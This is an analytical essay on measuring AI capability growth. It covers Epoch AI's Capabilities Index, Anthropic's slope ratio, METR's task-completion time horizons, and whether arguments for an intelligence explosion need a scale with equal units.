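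The first analysis didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit better than a sudden bend. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, WeirdML and a smaller index of maths benchmarks. All except WeirdML gave strong evidence of acceleration.

A speed-up on this scale shows that capability grew faster only if points before and after the bend represent similar gains in capability. If progress was steady, a measured speed-up of 1.85 times would mean that a point gained after April 2024 represented about half as much capability as one gained before. At 1.3 times, the bottom of the range, the difference would be only about a quarter, which is much easier to believe.

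Ho and colleagues hoped the method could also give an early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. In simulations, they reliably detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. The simulations are good evidence that noise wouldn't hide such a change for long, but they can't show that the equation's assumptions hold for real benchmarks.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

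Anthropic has used its own version of the index for much the same purpose. Starting with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it has included scores on this version in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes the method as the same as Epoch AI's, with extra information from internal benchmarks, but notes that Anthropic shared the results only as a hard-to-read plot. According to a set of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the ECI.

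Anthropic summarised the trend with a slope ratio, which is the slope of the later part divided by the slope of the earlier part. A ratio of 2 means models now gain twice as many points a year as before. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, so it suits an interval scale, but it still changes if someone stretches one part of the scale more than another.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. The low end is close to Epoch AI's figure for 2024, while the high end would mean that a year now brings more progress than four years did before.

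A slope ratio can vary this much partly because it depends on where we end the earlier period. Epoch AI's public scores for record-setting models provide a rough example. Suppose we draw straight lines between chosen models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024 and ending with Fable 5.2. If we divide the period at GPT-5, in August 2025, the rate rises from about 15 to 19 points a year, a ratio of 1.3. If we divide it at Fable 5, in June 2026, the rate rises from about 15 to 27, a ratio of more than 1.8. The ratio is larger with the later division because one unusually high score then has more influence.

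Anthropic used the ratio to help judge whether AI was already greatly speeding up AI research, and credited the gains to human research. A bend in the scores can't settle that question, because more computing power, new human ideas and help from AI could each produce the same bend. Ruling out any of these causes requires evidence about how the research was done. For example, Mythos Preview couldn't have contributed to work that came before it, but earlier models could have.

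Globaia summarises a later assessment, published by METR in November 2026, which estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR also used Anthropic's index, but its figure was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Outsiders can recalculate the public ECI with other assumptions, but they can't do this with private scores on private tests.

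### Where the equal units come from

Lewis argues that the ECI's equal units come from the link function, not the data, just as IQ's come from the bell curve. The table shows how much capability a model gains with each rise in its score on one benchmark, using either a logistic curve or a straight line. The first gain is set to 1 in both cases.

| Rise in score | Gain on a logistic curve | Gain on a straight line |
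|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.31 |

The benchmark scores barely help to choose between a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. In the original study, both explained between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. Chess officials could check their curve against game results, but AI scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a similar check.

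Lewis nevertheless considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. It can change the gap between two similar models, but the broad trend would look much the same, partly because the benchmarks overlap. A model near the top of one benchmark is often near the middle of a harder one, where the two curves roughly agree.

Lewis also found that a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank, so a chart of ranks would look similar. But ranks would be a poor measure of speed. If a company divided one large improvement into 100 small releases, the rank of its best model would rise by 100 places instead of one, even though the final model would be the same. So a chart can keep its general shape even when its units are very unreliable.

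A more serious problem is that the ECI assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark. Each curve can shift or stretch sideways, but going from 50% to 73% must always represent the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. There is no obvious reason this should hold for science questions, maths problems and long programming tasks alike, and Lewis notes that some real curves fit the assumed shape better than others.

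We could drop this assumption and require only that better models have higher expected scores. The result would be similar to Mokken scaling, which ranks test-takers without measuring the distances between them. We could then replace every ECI value with its exponential and adjust every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted benchmark scores would be exactly the same, but the straight trend would become exponential.

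Lewis takes another odd consequence from Joel Michell, the critic of psychological measurement. Suppose every benchmark were a perfect test, so that any model below a certain capability scored 0% and any model above it scored 100%. The results would then give only the order of the models, because a score would not show how far a model was above or below that level. The distances between models come from those that succeed some of the time. It seems strange for a measure to lose its units as the tests become perfect, though Lewis allows that partial success may carry real information about ability.

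One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. The commenter may be right, but Epoch AI still says in its public explanation that the scale is linear and that changes in its slope indicate faster or slower progress.

### What a Rasch model would add

The Rasch model, which Wright recommended for human tests, is an item response model in which every question has the same slope. Lewis considers whether researchers could build an AI index this way, by choosing benchmarks that separate AI models equally sharply.

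With a Rasch model, a point would mean the same on every benchmark. Ten points currently multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, but they would then multiply the odds by the same factor everywhere. The comparison between two AI models would no longer depend on which benchmarks they were tested on.

When benchmarks have different slopes, which one is harder can depend on the model being tested. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for a model at 140 (39% against 25%) but harder for a model at 150 (59% against 72%). This pattern fails Luce and Tukey's test for equal units, which requires a consistent order. In a Rasch model, a benchmark that is easier for one AI model is easier for all of them.

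But researchers would have to discard many benchmarks, including popular ones, because their slopes differ. They would also need to test the result on new data, because the remaining benchmarks would have been chosen to fit the model.

Even a perfect Rasch index would measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. As with the pupils' mathematics test, those odds need not be proportional to the ability itself. Lewis therefore sees an unsatisfactory choice between a Rasch model and Mokken scaling. A Rasch model gives equal units for success on the test, which isn't quite what people want to know about. Mokken scaling applies more directly to the underlying ability but gives it no units. The ECI is between the two because it keeps the logistic curve but lets the slopes vary.

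### Could newer tests have produced the bend?

People design benchmarks to tell current AI models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Lewis suspects this caused at least part of the bend in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly for maths, programming and multi-step problems, just as companies began releasing models that were especially good at those tasks.

This could happen in a simplified index of two skills, where knowledge improves by a steady 4 points a year and reasoning by a steady 16. If the older tests give knowledge 75% of the weight and reasoning 25%, the index rises by 7 points a year. If newer tests reverse the weights, it rises by 13 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. That is almost exactly the speed-up Epoch AI found, although neither skill has accelerated.

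Lewis looked for signs of such a shift in the benchmarks' slopes. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as large, on average, as earlier ones, or about 2 times as large without a penalty that Epoch AI's old method placed on extreme slopes. One would expect this if the newer tests measured something on which the newer models differ especially strongly.

But steeper slopes alone don't bend the trend, because the equation accounts for them. In the example with models P, Q and R, a steeper new test correctly reduced R's lead from 20 points to 10. The index shows a false bend only if the newer benchmarks measure a different mix of abilities or don't follow the assumed curve. Lewis accepts that the steeper slopes are also consistent with an index that works properly. They could even be a side effect of the data, since most tested models have an ECI near 150, and the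 easiest and hardest benchmarks have too few useful scores to estimate a slope reliably.

The other measures in Epoch AI's April report loosely fit Lewis's account. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and because it is a single test, its mix of tasks can't shift as the index's can. But it could have missed a real speed-up, because its unusual machine-learning problems cover very little of what models can do. The maths index did accelerate, though perhaps less than the full ECI. It contains one benchmark from before 2024, whose slope is 30% to 40% smaller than those of the newer and harder ones.

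METR's time horizons seemed to provide the best independent support for acceleration. Epoch AI found that their growth also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. But Lewis argues that METR's test similarly combines different collections of tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly very short software actions, while most of the rest are longer tasks from another collection. Models' scores begin to rise faster at roughly the point where they have finished the first group and started on the second.

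Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, because a model must get many steps right in a row. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 97%. They are hard to tell apart on a one-step task, but on a 20-step task the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 54%. So even if models became more reliable at each step at a constant rate, their scores could start rising faster once they reached the longer tasks. The bends in the ECI and in time horizons would then both come from how researchers put the tests together, and the bend in time horizons would be much weaker confirmation of the one in the ECI.

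A common cause could equally be a real improvement in reasoning. If reasoning matters more for advanced work than simple work, an index that gives reasoning more weight at higher levels may even track useful capability better than one with fixed weights. Lewis calls the evidence for the rival explanation far from conclusive, and expects the acceleration would weaken only a little if the index used only benchmarks older than the models they test.

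Recalculating the index from separate sets of older and newer benchmarks would be a more direct check. Lewis decided against it because the data are already sparse, and with even fewer benchmarks, noise could hide a real bend.

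## Does the length of tasks AI can do measure its intelligence?

The ECI's equal units come from an assumed curve. METR tried to get better units by using time, which is defined outside the test. It rates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it, and rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring, and cite the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability, as an earlier example.

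### Timing people and testing machines

METR's test set from early 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI systems, and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would make it two and a half.

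Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length to these results, which amounts to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the system's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. If a system has a horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 1, every doubling of task length halves its odds of success. It should succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR also reports the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which for this system would be 15 minutes.

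This is the equation behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. METR improves on the ECI by timing people to measure difficulty, whereas Epoch AI has to estimate it from the AI systems' scores.

A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR excludes long jobs that someone could easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

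### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in about six years. An exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line did. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential trend is a real finding about task length.

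The rate of growth is less certain than its general shape. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test set from 170 tasks to 228, corrected or removed some faulty ones, and retested 14 systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times before and after these changes, from which the yearly growth in brackets is calculated.

| Systems included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
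| From 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| From 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

The top row is a weak test of the new tasks, because METR reused its old results for the earliest systems. In the other rows, the systems are mostly the same and only the tasks changed much, but measured growth is considerably faster. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. The measured growth rate therefore depends on which tasks someone chose to time, even though minutes are good units.

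The later rows also show faster growth than the top one, because growth sped up in 2024, as the ECI's did. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Publicly available systems had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

The older test set was running out of difficult tasks before METR replaced it. None of its tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and METR labels any horizon on that set above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is barely above the estimate for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

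Long tasks are also hard to time. In METR's original study, people had to stop after eight hours. The 2026 set has 31 tasks that should take at least that long, but METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares such estimates with measured times and finds that 80% are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, so these errors probably inflate the best systems' horizons. One rough correction would reduce those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

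A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has published. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks, at which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how noisy the measure is.

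The curve itself can behave oddly too. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has a single slope for all lengths, and a few failures on easy tasks force that slope to be shallow, which keeps the predicted success rate on long tasks high. Without those failures the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% sooner. A system obviously doesn't become less capable by failing less often. (Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, which makes more sense.)

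Many of these problems affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles but the time between doublings stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with various allowances for uncertainty in the human times. These changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time by no more than 10%. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, for instance, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

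Some work is hard to score, whatever its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train systems by trial and error on problems that a computer can check, but this kind of training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but a doubling time measured on checkable tasks may not apply to them.

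### Human time and difficulty

Even if METR could solve all these problems, concluding that intelligence has doubled because task length has doubled would require assuming that intelligence is proportional to task length. The measure would still be appealing for claims about growth, because task length can double without anyone having to assume a bell curve.

Lewis argues that it probably isn't, because the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty:

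$$\text{time} \approx 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

An adult who knows the times tables can answer 7 × 8 far faster than a child who has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks of studying textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer in an afternoon. Few people would conclude from the difference in time that the student is dozens of times better at mathematics.

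Suppose tasks come in levels, and each level takes people three times as long as the one below, say 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 90 minutes and four and a half hours. If AI advances one level a year, the length of the tasks it can do triples every year. If the levels are also equal steps in ability, its ability rises by the same amount each year. Under this account, the exponential curve in METR's chart comes from how people's working time grows with difficulty, and would appear even if AI were improving by equal amounts.

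Psychologists have found that the times people take, for everything from pressing a button to finishing an untimed test, tend to vary by multiples, and common statistical models treat a person's ability as a factor that multiplies or divides the time. Lewis also mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired when both did tasks from METR's own code. So the length of a task depends on which group of people is timed. Using a faster group would shorten all the horizons without changing the doubling time much.

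But this evidence doesn't determine whether ability is the speed factor or its logarithm. If one person does everything ten times as fast as another, we can call that ten times the ability or one extra step of ability, and both descriptions predict the same completion times. Similarly, a difference in chess skill can be expressed as winning odds or as a difference in Elo ratings.

Lewis's other evidence is that the logarithm of a system's horizon rises almost in a straight line with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes. The horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of score. The raw scores plotted over time follow two nearly straight lines that meet around 2024, rather than an exponential curve.

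The 6 points per doubling follow largely from how METR spaced its tasks. There are nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, and a system completes roughly everything below its horizon, each doubling must add about 100/17, or 6, points. If METR had instead spaced its tasks evenly in minutes, with as many between 20 and 21 hours as in the first hour, the raw score would have risen in proportion to the horizon, and so would have grown exponentially as the horizon did. We therefore can't use the raw score to decide which scale is right for ability.

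Nguyen and Fithian provide somewhat better evidence. They estimated each system's ability with a model that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, then compared the results with METR's horizons. After they adjusted the zero and the unit, the abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of the horizons (an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). Over the whole range, then, multiplying the horizon by a given factor corresponds closely to a fixed gain in the log-odds of success. The main exception is the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship to stay linear for tasks longer than those in the set. Even a perfect match would support the logarithm as a measure of ability only to someone who already accepts log-odds as the right scale.

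### One update against everything before it

Lewis therefore also tests the linear reading by asking what it would imply. In the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. If ability is proportional to the horizon, this one update added more ability than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

| Period | Added minutes | Doublings |
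|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (two seconds) to Opus 4.5 | 293 | 13.1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

Measured in doublings of task length, the progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which is still impressive for ten weeks. If ability were instead proportional to task length, GPT-4, with a task length of four minutes, would have had about half a per cent of Opus 4.6's ability.

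The comparison partly depends on an unusually large and uncertain jump. Lewis notes that the update was only about 40% as large as everything before it when measured by the 80% horizon. But any quantity that doubles at regular intervals eventually produces the same kind of result. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the last 3.6 months always add as much as all the time before them.

For some quantities, a gain that large isn't strange. If the world's computing power doubles every year, the world adds as much in the latest year as it had at the start of it. The Opus comparison is a good argument only for people who already think ability doesn't behave like computing power, though most people probably do. They may have found Opus 4.6 noticeably better than Opus 4.5, but not by more than Opus 4.5 was better than nothing. Adding a constant to the horizon, or multiplying the horizon by a constant,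 doesn't help, because the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would still be larger than the gain from nothing to Opus 4.5. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to rescale the horizon nonlinearly, and then equal differences in horizon no longer represent equal differences in ability.

### Time as the currency of work

One can also accept the conclusion and decide that our intuitions are wrong. Lewis considers the possibility that people perceive ability as they perceive sound and light, where a large physical increase feels modest. Task length would then be the real measure of ability, and steady gains on a mathematics test would hide exponential improvement. A child who goes from learning times tables to earning a doctorate really would have improved by many orders of magnitude.

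This view is consistent, but it makes large multiples less impressive. If people differ by factors of thousands, an AI system could be a hundred times better than the average person and still be far below the best. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. Accepting this view also means giving up one of the main attractions of time horizons, that they are supposed to be intuitive.

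A more modest defence treats the horizon as a measure of economic usefulness rather than intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. The evidence is weak so far. According to Lewis, horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies found that using AI changed programmers' productivity by between −20% and +20%, with many caveats. Around the same time, some programmers told Lewis that they no longer wrote code by hand, but METR's chart shows no unusual jump at that point.

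METR's definition of a task suggests one reason why a system's usefulness needn't be proportional to its horizon. If a company can break a week's work into one-hour pieces, a system with a horizon of a few hours can already do most of it, and a longer horizon adds little. If the work can't be broken up, a system is of limited use until its horizon approaches a week, when it suddenly becomes very valuable.

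### From tidy tasks to real jobs

METR warns against reading its chart as a measure of AI in general. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so their lengths are closer to the time a new employee or a freelancer would need than to the time someone who knows the project would need. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks. They also did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. A success rate of 50% is also too low for many jobs, but METR doesn't report horizons for 99% success because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

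METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure may not work at all, because a time horizon means little unless AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian mention that when METR tried tasks about understanding videos, the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI systems would succeed.

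If the messiness of real work shortens the horizon by a constant factor, the horizon still grows exponentially at the same rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. For the same systems at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that factor stayed constant and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for real work would trail the chart by about 18 months.

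That calculation works only if the discount stays the same. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted, so the discount was getting larger. Four months is a short period, and some of the gap may come from requests that no system could have fulfilled. But if the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time will be too short for ordinary work, even when that work is measured in the same minutes.

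## What do arguments about an intelligence explosion need from a measure?

People made most of the progress that chess ratings, the ECI and time horizons record. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The best-known argument for such an explosion needs little measurement.

In 1965 Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, until machines were far more intelligent than people.

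The repeated step in the argument requires only that each machine be better than its designer, which stays true under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order. The claim that machines end up far ahead of people requires more than order. Suppose the best human scores 100 and successive machines score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine beats its designer, but none ever reaches 120. Replacing each score with 100 divided by its distance from 120 preserves the order, but the human now gets 5 and the machines get 10, 20 and 40, doubling with every generation. If the scores carry only order, nobody can say whether these machines are far ahead of people or slightly ahead.

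### How large each step has to be

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns Good's reasoning into numbered premises. He defines superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares two gaps, so applying it requires a scale with equal units, or at least some limit on how unequal the units are.

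Chalmers also sets a minimum size for each step. The first machine more intelligent than people is more intelligent than its designer by some amount, and every later machine must exceed its own designer by at least as much. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains could shrink exponentially towards a limit, as they do in the series that never reaches 120. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that the minimum step excludes this by definition. That is true, but someone can still doubt that each machine can produce a successor that much better.

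Chalmers calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". A teacher in one of his audiences showed its importance with a parallel argument about teaching. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would make the gains shrink.

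To state the thesis precisely, Chalmers suggests treating the minimum step as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough to reach that multiple. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

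Percentages are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, and Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose the best human scores 100, so that a machine 100 times as intelligent scores 10,000. On a scale of base-10 logarithms, the human scores 2, and "100 times as intelligent" means a score of 200. Each machine's 10% gain on the original scale adds only 0.041 on the logarithmic one, so the series takes nearly 4,800 generations to reach 200, compared with 49 to reach 10,000 on the original scale.

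Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuition. This is a sensible way to keep "superintelligence" meaningful, but intuition is a weak guide to how large a gap in intelligence is. GPT-5, for example, struck many people as a smaller advance than it appeared to be on Ho and colleagues' scale.

A similar problem affects Chalmers's reply to Robin Hanson, who had suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that 3 points a decade would add only about 90 IQ points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. He is probably right, but IQ scores can't show it because they only rank people against other people. Ninety points is six standard deviations, a lead over the average that about one person in a billion has today, and there is no way to compare that lead with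 the gap between a human and a mouse on the same scale.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. If people can build systems with more G than they have, G explodes and H rises too.

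This is a good answer to people who doubt that intelligence is one thing, because a single self-improving skill is enough. However, the "proportionate" condition still depends on ratios of G, so it can fail if someone replaces G with its logarithm. The link between G and H is much less demanding because it only requires H to pass every level once G is high enough. This remains true if someone replaces either G or H with its logarithm.

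Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences between designs. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. It also isn't obvious that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since Turing's work is a reason to think it was large. Calling the difference small also assumes a unit of design ability, which nobody has supplied.

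### Thinking faster and thinking better

Unlike intelligence, speed has a unit, and in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff used speed to describe a different kind of explosion. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers make the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

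Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines intelligent programs living in a virtual world. If the programs and their world speed up equally, the only change the inhabitants might notice is that the outside world slows down. People outside see the programs think faster and eventually can't follow what is going on. If only one program speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but it receives less information per hour of its own time.

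Faster thinking also can't fix every weakness. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Chalmers also separates speed from intelligence, but he imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks this being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

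Both examples are convincing, because more speed helps a mind only with tasks it could eventually finish anyway. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a single genius who did five years' work in one second would be thinking about 158 million times faster. That speedup would transform any field in which geniuses make progress, but a dog with the same speedup would still not know the rules of chess.

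Hutter also asks whether intelligence can explode if it has an upper limit, as the Legg–Hutter score does. Chess has a perfect strategy, so he gives perfect play an intelligence of 1 and imagines a program whose intelligence at time t is t. The program improves at a constant rate and becomes perfect at time 1. On a scale of 1/(1 − intelligence), the same program scores 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9, and infinity at time 1.

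Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 plays only slightly better than one at 0.5. He doubts that the infinite score would reflect a real explosion. But he suggests that among nearly perfect agents, a minute advantage might decide which ones survive, as a split second can decide a race. The scale with the infinite score may therefore better describe how much the program's advantage matters, even if the original scale better describes how well it plays.

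### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks the key issue is how much an AI gains by using its mental work to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the crucial number is k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

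He describes three possibilities for AI self-improvement. It could fizzle out, if each round of improvement allows only a smaller one next. It could resemble the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Or it could explode, because an AI can reinvest its gains in its own speed, size and algorithms, which humans have never been able to do with their brains.

Unlike neutrons in a chain reaction, intelligence is hard to count, and what comes out of each step is not the same kind of thing as what went in. In the argument for a fizzle, an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w), because most problems require exponentially more computing for each further step. With 1,000 units of work and base-10 logarithms, the AI gets back 3. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and invests all 1,003, it gets back 3.001. Further rounds add practically nothing.

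Adding the 3 to the 1,000 assumes that one point of performance equals one unit of work. If each extra point instead let the AI do ten times as much work, 3 points would mean a thousandfold increase. The assumption can easily be wrong. In chess, for example, each equal gain in Elo multiplies a program's odds of winning by the same factor. Calculating k for intelligence requires knowing how much design work each improvement makes possible.

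The reactor also shows why the length of each cycle matters. The reaction grew slowly because a few of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

Yudkowsky thinks the debate shouldn't wait for a definition of intelligence. People could sensibly ask why fire is hot before they knew what fire was, and a premature definition may build in a wrong theory. For example, in 2010 Matt Mahoney defined self-improvement as an increase in the length of the shortest program that describes an isolated system. That length can grow no faster than the logarithm of time, which seems to make an explosion impossible. But an AI could invent powerful technologies without improving in this sense, so the proof doesn't settle what AI will do. Yudkowsky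 suggests studying forms of growth that relate more directly to what people can observe.

### The case against accelerating growth

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent quantity, but he doubts that it will grow fast enough for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Many supporters of the idea expect machines to become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and ordinary exponential growth would take a while to do this. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

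Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity by a fixed date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, not just a short burst of fast growth. A 1960 model of world population extrapolated past growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

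He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, although the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling.

The semiconductor figure depends on what counts as output. In that figure, every doubling counts as the same amount of progress, so researchers' productivity fell as each doubling took more work. But later doublings added far more transistors, so productivity rose enormously if output is measured in transistors added. The evidence from drugs is more secure because an approved drug is a reasonable unit, though some drugs matter much more than others.

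Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks doesn't need a scale of intelligence either. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast. He makes a similar argument about physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip makes the chip harder to cool.

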